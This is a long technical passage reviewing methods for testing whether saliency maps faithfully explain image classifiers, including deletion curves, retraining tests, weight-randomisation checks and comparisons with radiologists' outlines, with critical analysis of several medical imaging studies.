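α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. If D_o is 0.40 and D_e is 0.50, α is 0.20, so the rankings agree only slightly more than random rankings would. The paper also tests whether the scores of different saliency methods rise and fall together across images, and whether different scores for the same method agree.

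Tomsett and colleagues used a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 to compare four saliency methods with an edge detector, which finds outlines without using the network. They scored the maps by AOPC in both orders of removal, and by the correlation between each pixel's saliency and the effect of changing that pixel alone. They replaced pixels with either the dataset's average or random colors.

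In an experiment that tested single pixels in tiny photographs, the scores given to saliency maps varied widely, were sensitive to details such as the replacement value, and could be unreliable for individual maps. The scores also did not all measure the same property. A method can therefore have the best average score and still produce a worse map than its rivals for many individual images. This matters in a clinic, where a radiologist looks at one map for one patient. The results may not apply to the same degree to large regions of a radiograph, but the same checks of the scores' consistency would work there.

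A comparison of saliency methods should also test each method with several fills, to show whether the best-scoring method depends on the fill. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) propose separating the choice of fill from the choice of method in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*.

### Retraining on the altered images

ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to deal with unfamiliar images by training a new network on them. The steps are:

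1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every image.
2. Choose a share of pixels, such as the top 30% of each map, and replace them with a fixed value in all the images.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images, with the same architecture and the same starting weights as the original.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
5. Repeat the process for other shares, other saliency methods and a random order.

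If the maps found the important pixels, the new network's accuracy should be much lower than the original's. The new network has seen the fill during training, so a drop in accuracy is better evidence that the images have lost useful information than it would be without retraining.

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model from the original. Suppose that in a set of radiographs the style of the letter "L" and the presence of a nodule each predict the label perfectly, and that the original network uses only the letter. A faithful saliency method highlights the letter. After the tester removes the letter from every image, the new network learns to use the nodule and remains perfectly accurate, so ROAR gives the faithful method a bad score. A method that highlights both the letter and the nodule would score much better, because the new network would have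 nothing left to learn from, even though the original network did not use the nodule.

ROAR is more convincing as a test of where a dataset holds information about its labels. It can help someone look for possible shortcuts, but it doesn't show which of them a hospital's existing classifier uses. The cropping experiment by DeGrave and colleagues had the same limitation.

A retrained network can also learn the class from the outline of the removed pixels. This information leak led Rong and colleagues to propose ROAD, a test that needs no retraining.

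As Tomsett and colleagues point out, ROAR can score a saliency method but not an individual map. It also takes a lot of computation. Comparing five saliency methods and a random pixel order, with five different shares of pixels removed and three networks for each combination, requires 90 training runs.

### Maps trained to score well

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network to produce maps that do well on these curves. The classifier under study stays fixed. For each training image, the procedure is:

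1. The second network gives every pixel a score.
2. The software draws a random number k and keeps the k highest-scoring pixels, after adding some random noise to the scores.
3. It fills the other pixels with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or random noise, chosen at random.
4. The classifier runs on the result, and training adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the class that the classifier gave the complete image.

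Because k varies, the second network has to rank all the pixels rather than select one fixed set. Møller and colleagues tested this method, Ra-NEM, on 1,000 ordinary photographs with four classifiers and scored each map by its insertion area minus its deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 and *RISE* 0.422. The closest competitor, Information Bottleneck Attribution, averaged 0.455 but ran on only three of the classifiers. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind *RISE*.

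A high score is some evidence that a method's maps reflect the classifier if the method was designed without these curves, but for Ra-NEM it mostly shows that the training worked. The test used zeros for deletion and a blur for insertion, and training used both fills too. The second network could therefore have learned how the classifier reacts to these fills as well as which content the classifier uses.

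The scores for one classifier, ConvNeXt, show how much the fill matters:

| Method | Noise | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| *RISE* | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The order of the methods stays the same, which is encouraging. But Ra-NEM's lead over *RISE* shrinks from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with a blur, and all three fills were used in Ra-NEM's training. A test with a fill not used in its training, such as inpainted tissue, would be more independent.

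Møller and colleagues also removed pixels from images, most salient first, until the predicted class changed. On ResNet-50, this took 17% of the image for Ra-NEM and 24% for *RISE*. This test measures whether the most salient pixels are necessary more directly than the training did, since the training only rewarded keeping them. However, they again replaced the removed pixels with zeros.

A map trained to keep the classifier confident doesn't need to highlight all the evidence. In the two-nodule image, showing the classifier one nodule is enough to bring its output to 3.0, so ranking the second nodule above healthy lung doesn't improve the training objective.

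There may also be no ranking of pixels that is best at every step. Such a ranking exists only if the best set of n pixels is always contained in the best set of n + 1, a condition Møller and colleagues call monotonicity and consider arguably unrealistic for many models. For example, suppose a classifier for enlarged hearts needs both edges of the heart to judge its width. One lung patch alone gives a probability of 0.3, either heart edge alone gives 0.1, the lung patch with one edge gives 0.4, and the two edges together give 0.9. The best single patch is the lung patch, but the best pair is the two edges, so no ranking can be best at both steps.

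### Transformers for blood cells and breast ultrasound

Medical studies now use these curves to recommend saliency methods. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) compared Grad-CAM with Gradient Attention Rollout on four transformers, using 520 microscope images of blood cells in eight classes and 117 breast ultrasound images in three classes. They concluded that Grad-CAM did better on every transformer and gave the most faithful maps with a model called DINO.

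Their figures support the second conclusion but not the first. The table gives the areas under the deletion and insertion curves for each model. Lower is better for deletion and higher for insertion.

| Images and model | Grad-CAM, deletion | Grad-CAM, insertion | Rollout, deletion | Rollout, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, ViT | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Blood cells, DeiT | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
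| Blood cells, DINO | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Blood cells, Swin | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Ultrasound, ViT | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Ultrasound, DeiT | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Ultrasound, DINO | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Ultrasound, Swin | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Rollout has the better deletion area for ViT and Swin on both datasets. Grad-CAM scores better in ten of the sixteen comparisons, rollout scores better in five, and the two tie in one.

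The study reports no results for a random order, but comparing the insertion and deletion areas provides a rough substitute. If both tests use the same fill, a random order has the same expected area in each, because both pass through images with random pixels missing. A useful map should therefore have an insertion area clearly above its deletion area. For Grad-CAM on DINO, the insertion area minus the deletion area is 0.48 on blood cells and 0.21 on ultrasound. For Grad-CAM on Swin, it is −0.30 on blood cells, which suggests that the map's order was worse than random. For rollout, the difference never exceeds 0.09. Testers sometimes use a blur for insertion and a plain fill for deletion, and the comparison would be less exact if this study did so.

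DINO's better areas also don't prove that its decisions are easier to explain, because the four models may react differently to the fill.

The result also depends on which class's probability the tester follows. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, followed the probability of the correct class, whereas Møller and colleagues followed that of the predicted class. The choice matters when the classifier is wrong. Suppose it classifies a malignant scan as benign, and a faithful map for "benign" highlights the misleading tissue. Removing that tissue should lower the probability of "benign" and may raise that of "malignant". A deletion curve for the correct class would then rise, and the map would look unfaithful.

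### When random tiles do as well

Digital pathology slides are so large that software divides each one into many small tiles, which the classifier combines into one output. Jung, Choi and colleagues added tiles in order of importance and counted how many a classifier needed to reach 90% confidence in the correct class (*Are Compact Rationales Free?*, 2026). Among their lung cancer examples, one slide needed a single tile and another needed 103.

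They also trained a small network to select tiles and compared its selections with random tiles. The table gives the AUC when the classifier saw 32 tiles of each slide.

| Cancer | All tiles | 32 random tiles | 32 selected tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.954 |
| Breast | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.885 |
| Prostate | 0.989 | 0.931 | 0.945 |

On the lung slides, random tiles did slightly better than selected ones. Tumor tissue can fill much of a slide, so many different sets of tiles may contain enough evidence. A high output after insertion therefore doesn't show that the classifier relied on the inserted tiles in the complete slide. Removing those tiles might have little effect for the same reason. Jung and colleagues treat insertion and deletion as complementary checks that cannot replace each other, and no single ranking did best on all of their measures.

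### Planting a patch and restoring the original

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, also retrained a network on altered images, but they added content instead of removing it. They used 21,165 chest radiographs labeled as normal, COVID-19, lung opacity or viral pneumonia. They put a small patch on 10% of the training images and gave those images a chosen wrong label.

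The retrained network assigned the chosen label to more than 95% of test images with a patch. Its accuracy on unaltered images averaged 93.4%, compared with 94.0% for the original network. The researchers could then replace the pixels that a saliency map highlighted with those from the unaltered radiograph. If the classifier returned to its original answer, the map had covered enough of the patch to cancel its influence.

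In this test, the tester knows the original pixels and can use them to fill the gap. With maps made from plain gradients, restoring the highlighted pixels recovered the original answer in 68% of images when the patch was a 20-pixel square in the corner, but in only 20% when it was a 60-pixel square. The maps may have covered too little of the larger patch, so enough of it remained to influence the network.

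A map that highlighted the entire image would score 100%, so the result means little without the size of the highlighted area. The network also learned an artificial clue with a sharp boundary, and a method that finds this patch may do worse with the faint, spread-out signs of a real infection. For a real infection, there is also no unaltered version of the same radiograph to compare against.

### Perturbing pixels inside and outside a tumor region

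Kaprekar, Gudigar and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-level attention CNN-transformer based framework for the detection of brain tumor*, used deletion to support a claim about a specific region. Their network sorted MRI slices into three kinds of tumor and a healthy class, and they applied the test to 906 slices with tumors. It works as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map that combines gradients with the network's internal activations.
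2. Keep the pixels in the top 10% of the map, clean up the mask and call its largest connected part the tumor region.
3. Take the 1% of all pixels with the highest saliency, about 500 in a slice of 224 × 224, and divide them into those inside the region and those outside.
4. Replace the inside pixels with the average brightness, then the outside pixels, and record the class score after each step.
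5. Scale the scores to the range from 0 to 1. For each group, compute the drop, which is 1 minus the area under its part of the curve.

They also calculate a separation, which is the inside drop divided by the sum of both drops. A high value is supposed to show that the network depends more on the tumor region than on other salient pixels. The averages for the three tumor types were between 0.35 and 0.37. At a value of 0.36, the outside drop is about 1.8 times the inside drop.

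If the inside pixels stay replaced while the test continues outside, as the description implies, the order of replacement largely determines this result. Suppose replacing the inside pixels lowers the scaled score evenly from 1.0 to 0.1, and replacing the outside pixels then lowers it from 0.1 to 0. The inside pixels account for nine tenths of the fall. But the average score is 0.55 during the inside phase and 0.05 during the outside phase, so the drops from 1.0 are 0.45 and 0.95, and the separation is 0.32. The outside pixels look more important only because the score was already low when their replacement began.

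If the score never rises during such a test, the separation cannot exceed 0.5, however important the inside pixels are. Every score in the outside phase is then no higher than any score in the inside phase, so the outside drop is at least as large. Restoring the inside pixels before testing the outside ones would have avoided this problem, but a separation of 0.36 would then mean that the outside pixels mattered more, which contradicts Kaprekar and colleagues' interpretation. The separation therefore doesn't support their claim, whether or not they restored the inside pixels.

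They also point to the steady fall in the score as the inside pixels disappear. Removing random pixels could also lower the score, and the study reports no random control. Scaling the scores can hide the size of the fall. If each curve is scaled to its own minimum and maximum, a drop from 0.99 to 0.98 looks the same as one from 0.99 to 0.01.

Another difficulty is that the "tumor region" comes from the saliency map. A radiologist judged its location correct in 87.6% of the slices. In the others, the test compared two groups of salient pixels that may both have been outside the tumor. In a separate comparison of 11 saliency methods, which removed each map's most salient pixels, the study's own map ranked ninth.

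A sound version would replace each group alone in the intact slice, then both together, using equal numbers of pixels. In this invented example, the outputs are in log odds:

| Pixels replaced | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| Inside only | 2.0 |
| Outside only | 2.0 |
| Both | −1.0 |

Removing either group alone lowers the output by 2.0. In a sequential test, whichever group is removed second appears to lower it by 3.0. Averaging over the two orders gives each group's Shapley value, 2.5. The tester would also need to test random pixels from the same parts of the brain, and would need an expert's outline of the tumor to draw conclusions about the tumor itself.

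### What a move adds

Even a well-designed deletion test measures only how much the output depends on content in its current location, not whether the same content would matter elsewhere. Suppose one classifier responds to nodules anywhere in the lungs and another only to nodules in the upper lungs. Both give log odds of 3.0 for a radiograph with a nodule near the top. Deleting the nodule lowers both to −1.0, so the test does not distinguish the two classifiers.

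| Classifier | Nodule removed from the upper lung | Nodule then pasted at the lung base |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to nodules anywhere | −4.0 | +4.0 |
| Responds only in the upper lungs | −4.0 | 0 |

Deleting the nodule or inserting it in its original place gives the same result for both classifiers. Only moving it distinguishes them, because the nodule stays in the image but its location changes. If the nodule loses its effect after the move, the tester still has to rule out other explanations, such as a visible seam or different surrounding tissue.

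Moving the nodule can also correct a misleading deletion result. If the nodule starts at the base of the lung, removing it has no effect on the second classifier, and a tester might conclude that it cannot recognize nodules. Moving the nodule to the upper lung, however, raises the classifier's output by 4.0.

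## Randomisation tests, expert outlines and images with known answers

Researchers can also check a saliency map without removing or moving what it highlights. They can randomise the classifier's weights and see whether the map changes, compare the map with a radiologist's outline, measure whether maps and the classifier's outputs change together, or build images in which only one region determines the label.

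### Randomizing weights and labels

An edge detector uses no classifier, but its output can look like a convincing saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests to catch saliency methods whose maps also don't depend on the classifier.

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputes the map for the same image. In the cascading version, the tester starts at the output layer and works back towards the input until every layer is random. In another version, the tester randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.

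The second test shuffles the training images' labels and trains a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on unfamiliar images, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images' content. If its maps look like those of the properly trained network, the saliency method reveals nothing about how images relate to labels.

Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of maps using several measures. These included the Spearman correlation, which compares how the two maps rank the pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares their brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch. Identical maps have an SSIM of 1.

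Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but sets negative values to zero as it passes back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores. For a photograph of a bird, the outline was still recognizable after they had randomized several blocks of layers. But when they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately.

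A heat map that shows only the size of each pixel's score can hide a change in sign after randomisation. One simple method calculates the score by multiplying a pixel's brightness by its gradient. Suppose a dark pixel has a brightness of 0 and a bright one 0.9, with gradients of 1.0 and −2.0. Their scores are 0 and −1.8. If randomisation changes the gradients to −0.5 and 1.0, the scores become 0 and 0.9. The bright pixel stands out on the map both times, although it first counted against the class and now counts for it.

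### Objections to the weight test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a sound method fail a randomisation test. In a picture of a single handwritten digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A randomised network may respond to it too, so its map can look like the trained network's even if the method's output depends on the network.

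They treat the classification task as a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses. Their corrected comparison averages over the tasks t that an image x could belong to:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

The original randomisation test compared saliency maps from trained and random networks, but only for ordinary tasks such as identifying a digit. Yona and Greenfeld added a task in which the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. For the network trained on this task, guided backpropagation produced a map that clearly differed from the random network's.

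This shows that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the network. But its failure on ordinary images still matters to anyone who uses it on similar ones, because its maps of those images can't be used to tell a trained network from a random one. The weight test may be uninformative for the same reason on a radiograph with one bright nodule in an otherwise clear lung. Radiographs that also contain a conspicuous but irrelevant object would make a better test.

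Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, raise two further objections. The first is that the test rewards noise. For corresponding patches A and B of two maps, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, the SSIM is

(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

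where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose the means are equal, both variances are 0.04 and C₂ is 0.0009. If half of the pattern survives randomization, so that the covariance is 0.02, the SSIM is about 0.51. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and the SSIM is only 0.01. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, which may explain part of their success.

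The second objection is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If the network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact part and g the randomized part, a pixel that doesn't affect φ can't affect the output, whatever the weights in g. A faithful map gives that pixel a low score before and after randomization, so the two maps should stay partly similar. In a ResNet, skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained correlated with the original scores.

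They also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the output back through the network, did much better than gradient methods in a test that covered regions with blurred copies. The weight test ranked the gradient methods higher. Covering tests have their own faults, so this disagreement does not show which ranking is right, but together with the SSIM result it is a good reason not to rank saliency methods by how much their maps change.

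### Revised versions and recent uses

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the randomisation test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomises the network from the bottom up. With less noise in the maps, gradient methods lost some of their advantage. The largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explained only a small part of the difference.

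The other version does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and computes the entropy ξ = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of pixels in bin i. The result is

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e))/ξ(e)

where e is the original map and ê is the map from a fully random network. For example, a map with 90% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in another has an entropy of 0.33. If randomization spreads the pixels evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the score is about 3.3.

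However, entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so the score would be zero if randomization shifted the whole highlighted area from the lung to the shoulder. Hedström and colleagues found that no method was consistently best in this test across the networks and datasets they tried.

The original test also lacked a rule for when a map has changed enough. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, propose counting a method as sensitive to a layer if randomizing that layer lowers the SSIM below 0.99, a value they take from research on how people perceive image quality. For a whole dataset, they average 1 − SSIM over layers and images and require a result of at least 0.01. This threshold is so low that, in a ten-layer network, a method could pass even if its maps didn't change when nine of the layers were randomized. If randomizing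 the tenth lowered the SSIM to 0.80, the average would be 0.02.

Recent studies still use weight randomization. Chapagai and colleagues randomized only the classification layer and then the last block of their chest radiograph networks, so Binder and colleagues' second objection applies. *LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, treated a drop in the average size of the saliency scores as confirmation that they came from learned weights. A drop in size is weaker evidence than a change in the pattern, because halving the output layer's weights would halve every value in a gradient map without changing which tissue ranked highest.

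In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from a new method, SplitLRP, barely changed when the last three layers of a VGG-16 were randomised, with a Spearman correlation of about 1.00. The paper treats this test as a complementary check because of the known objections to it. But the randomised layers contain all the weights that separate one class from another, so maps that don't depend on them probably can't show why the network chose a particular class.

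*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. Given the objections, "necessary" is too strong a word for meeting a fixed similarity threshold. It is much harder to dispute the underlying requirement that a map depend on the classifier it is supposed to explain.

### Eight methods on two chest radiograph datasets

The most detailed medical application of these ideas is Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They used 10,675 radiographs from a pneumothorax dataset with pixel-level outlines and 14,863 from a pneumonia dataset with boxes around the affected areas. They tested eight saliency methods on four criteria:

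- Localization: how well the map overlaps the outline or box.
- Randomization: whether the map changes when the whole network is random.
- Repeatability: whether two networks with the same architecture, trained separately, give similar maps.
- Reproducibility: whether two different architectures, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, give similar maps.

For localization, they compared each method with the average of all training outlines, which is the same for every patient, and with a network trained to find the abnormality. For repeatability and reproducibility, the baselines were an SSIM of 0.5 and the similarity between two trained localization networks. Counting the methods that failed each comparison gives:

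| Criterion | Baseline | Failed, pneumothorax | Failed, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | Average outline | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Localization | Localization network | 8 | 8 |
| Randomization | Maps of different images | 5 | 2 |
| Repeatability | SSIM of 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Repeatability | Localization network | 8 | 7 |
| Reproducibility | SSIM of 0.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Reproducibility | Localization network | 8 | 8 |

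Every method therefore failed at least one criterion, but some failures are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than others. Two separately trained networks may rely on different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ. A localization network is trained on expert outlines, so its output should match them better than a saliency map from a classifier trained without them.

On the pneumothorax images, the average outline had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.142. A score of 1 would mean that a map ranked every pixel inside the expert outline above every pixel outside it. The best method, XRAI, which groups Integrated Gradients scores into regions, reached 0.224. The other seven methods did worse than the average outline or were statistically indistinguishable from it. On the pneumonia images, two methods overlapped the boxes better when the network was random than when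 it was trained.

XRAI had the best localization on both datasets but failed the randomization test on both. Its maps often covered the right area, but they changed too little when the network's learned weights were randomized.

Guided backpropagation, which had failed in the original study, passed on both datasets, possibly in part because of the threshold Arun and colleagues used. To pass, a method had to produce maps of the same image from the trained and random networks that were less alike than the trained network's maps of different images were, on average. This partly corrects for noise, because a noisy method also produces very different maps for different images and so faces a stricter threshold.

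The results also depend on how the tester measures similarity. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, a short paper on the same pneumonia dataset, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) instead used rank correlation and overlap with the boxes. They also retrained the network with randomly flipped labels. Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests, but plain gradients and smoothed Integrated Gradients hardly changed. Those two methods passed the longer study's weight test on pneumonia.

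### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

CheXlocalize, a collection of expert outlines for chest radiographs, includes a human benchmark. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding in a test set of 668 radiographs. Three others then marked the same findings, which showed how closely one expert can be expected to match another.

The researchers tested seven saliency methods, three on DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4, and the other four on DenseNet-121 alone. They converted each map into an outline by thresholding it, then measured intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they cover. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 50 have an IoU of 50/150, or 0.33. The researchers also recorded the hit rate, the share of maps whose brightest pixel fell inside the expert's outline.

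Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, but it still fell short of the radiologists:

| Grad-CAM compared with the radiologists | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall over ten findings | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| 95% confidence interval | 18.2% to 29.6% | 23.1% to 35.5% |
| Shortfall for lung lesions | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| Findings with a significant shortfall | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The shortfall was larger for small findings and for elongated or irregular ones, as expected from a coarse heat map. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for consolidation (fluid or other material filling the lung's air spaces) and atelectasis. The radiologists often disagreed with each other about boundaries, and their highest average IoU was 0.72, for enlarged hearts.

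A classifier can be accurate even when its maps match expert outlines poorly. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the classifier's AUC was 0.969, but the map's brightest pixel was on the device only 36% of the time.

A map may overlap poorly with an expert's outline because the classifier uses the finding but the map points elsewhere, because the classifier uses other evidence that the map correctly highlights, or because both are wrong. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube to drain the air, and Arun and colleagues note that much of the tube may lie outside the outlined region. If a classifier recognizes pneumothorax by the tube, a faithful map highlights the tube and scores badly for overlap, while a map that highlights the pneumothorax scores well but misleads the reader about what the classifier used.

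Covering both regions, separately and with suitable controls, can help distinguish these cases:

| Covering the outlined finding | Covering the highlighted region | Likely reason for the low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Output falls | Little change | The map missed the evidence |
| Little change | Output falls | The classifier used other evidence |
| Output falls | Output falls | The map found only part of the evidence |
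| Little change | Little change | The evidence is redundant or lies elsewhere |

Jaheen used both overlap and a test of this kind to study 1,345 mammogram views with malignant lesions. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram and can hide a cancer. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell within 5 mm of the lesion in 58% of views of less dense breasts and 44% of views of dense ones.

Large lesions are easier to hit by chance, so Jaheen also calculated the ratio of the average saliency per pixel inside the lesion to that in the rest of the breast, and expressed it in bits, with each additional bit representing a doubling. For example, a lesion that covers 1% of the breast and receives 4% of the saliency has a ratio of (0.04/0.01)/(0.96/0.99), which is about 4.1, or about 2 bits. A uniform map scores 0 whatever the lesion's size.

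Grad-CAM scored 0.86 bits lower in dense breasts, where more of the lesions were clusters of calcium specks. Adjusting for differences between the cases, mainly this one, reduced the gap to 0.15 bits, which was no longer statistically significant. Most of the gap therefore came from the kind of lesion rather than from density itself, although density may also affect which lesions doctors find.

The classifiers also relied less on the lesions in dense breasts. The effect of filling in a lesion, relative to filling in similar regions elsewhere, was 0.34 log odds smaller in dense breasts than in less dense ones, or 0.24 after adjustment. With random weights, the Grad-CAM maps showed no gap between the two groups. The lower overlap in dense breasts therefore seems to come partly from what the classifiers had learned, not only from a fault in the maps.

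Larger networks do not reliably produce better-localised explanations, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which included radiographs with pneumothorax.

### Whether maps and outputs change together

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, asked whether a map changes when the classifier's prediction changes, and stays the same when the prediction does. Their measure, prediction-saliency correlation (PSC), compares the two changes over pairs of original and slightly altered images. In general form, it is

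corr(change from f(x) to f(x′), change from e(x) to e(x′))

where f is the classifier and e is the saliency method. Suppose three alterations change the output by 0, 1 and 4, and the map by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The correlation is 1. If the map changes by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 instead, it is −0.85.

The study tested seven saliency methods on 191,229 chest radiographs and 7,022 brain MRI images. On the radiographs, the highest PSC was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) for sensitivity, which is whether maps change with the prediction, and 0.12 (0.0 to 0.25) for robustness, which is whether maps stay the same when they should.

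The researchers searched for alterations that would change either the prediction or the map while leaving the other nearly the same. For enlarged hearts, one set of altered radiographs reduced a ResNet-152's AUC from 0.84 to 0.09, while the Grad-CAM maps still had an SSIM of 0.92 with the original maps. Another set left the AUC almost unchanged but shifted the Integrated Gradients maps toward a chosen target. Their SSIM was 0.93 with the target and only 0.43 with the original maps.

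Two radiologists examined 270 pairs of radiographs and identified the altered images correctly less than 44.8% of the time. The researchers also tested a commercial prototype without access to its internal details, and reduced its AUC by 8.6% but did not affect its maps.

These results show that a map can look normal when the prediction is badly wrong. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens with ordinary radiographs, because they come from a deliberate search for failures.

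A low PSC also does not prove that a map is unfaithful. A classifier that takes two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 2x₁ + x₂ has the gradient map (2, 1) for every image. Raising x₁ by 0.5 raises the output by 1 but leaves the map unchanged, and the map correctly describes the classifier in both images. Deep networks can behave similarly over small distances, so a small alteration may change the output a lot but barely change the gradients.

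Moving a region creates a more serious conflict. For the classifier that takes the highest patch score, moving a nodule intact leaves the output unchanged, and a faithful map should follow the nodule. This would score as poor robustness under PSC because the map changed and the prediction did not, while a map that stayed on the nodule's original location, now empty, would score as more robust.

The tester can avoid this by shifting the highlighted part of the original map by the same distance as the nodule before comparing the maps. The comparison then measures only the change that the move does not explain. As with equivariance, the highlighted part should move with the nodule only if the classifier treats both positions alike. The usual form of PSC suits small alterations that leave the anatomy in place.

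### Images in which the relevant region is known

None of these tests compares a map with the evidence the classifier used, because nobody knows what that evidence is in a real image. Researchers can get closer to this comparison by constructing the task themselves.

Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit, both to 99% accuracy. The images were the same for both tasks, so a saliency map that highlighted whatever was conspicuous would have looked the same for both networks. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the addition for the first network and the digit for the second.

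They also placed two small photographs side by side in random order. One came from five classes that determined the label, such as espresso or banana, and the other came from irrelevant classes, such as baboon or payphone. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs produced maps that highlighted the relevant photograph. Maps from the same architecture with random weights highlighted both photographs, as did maps from a pretrained network that had not been trained on the pairs. However, the evidence consists of example maps, and the trained network was only about 77% accurate, so it did not always extract the right information from the relevant photograph.

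The same idea works with objects pasted into scenes. If every object appears equally often in every scene, the object provides no information about the scene. The object should then have higher saliency for a network trained to name objects than for one trained to name scenes. Comparing the two networks cancels some of the saliency that the object has merely because it stands out.

A grid test combines several images of different classes into one larger image and computes a saliency map for one class at a time. In a grid of four, a uniform map puts 25% of its saliency in the correct cell. The tester can then swap two cells and check whether the saliency moves with them. Swapping leaves no hole to fill, although the grid may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Small tissue tiles suit grids better than chest radiographs do, because position within the chest matters in a radiograph.

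### When a known answer is still ambiguous

Controlling the labels determines which region contains the information, but not how a network combines it with the rest of the image. Suppose each image has a signal block in either the top or the bottom half. The block's brightness is +0.3 in positive images and −0.3 in negative ones, and the other half's brightness is 0. A classifier that outputs 10 × (top + bottom) is always right.

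The gradient is 10 for both halves in every image, so a gradient map highlights the empty half as strongly as the signal. This correctly shows that the classifier is sensitive to the empty half, since brightening it by 0.3 would change the output by 3, but a benchmark would count it as an error. Multiplying the gradient by the brightness gives 3 for the signal in a positive image and 0 for the empty half. The benchmark therefore has to specify whether a map should show how sensitive the output is to a region or how much the region's current brightness contributes to the output.

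The missing-half task is also ambiguous because a network could use either the blank area or the abrupt edge where the digit was cut to detect that the bottom is missing. A map that highlights only one of these may be right for one network and wrong for another.

A tester can check that the classifier relies on the intended object by altering the objects in the image. The output should change when the relevant object is changed, but not when the supposedly irrelevant object is replaced with another. If the irrelevant object does affect the output, the tester needs to revise the "correct" region before using it to grade saliency maps.

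### From constructed images to real disease

Researchers can insert synthetic lesions into scans of healthy people and label each scan by the lesion's shape. The relevant region is then the lesion, along with any traces of the insertion that differ between shapes. Adding a second lesion whose shape is unrelated to the label would make the test harder, because a map could no longer succeed by highlighting every bright spot. Running an edge detector on the same scans would show how much of a method's success comes from the lesions being conspicuous.

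The correct region is rarely so clear in real disease. As with the planted patches described earlier, a method that finds one compact synthetic lesion may miss faint signs spread over a large area.

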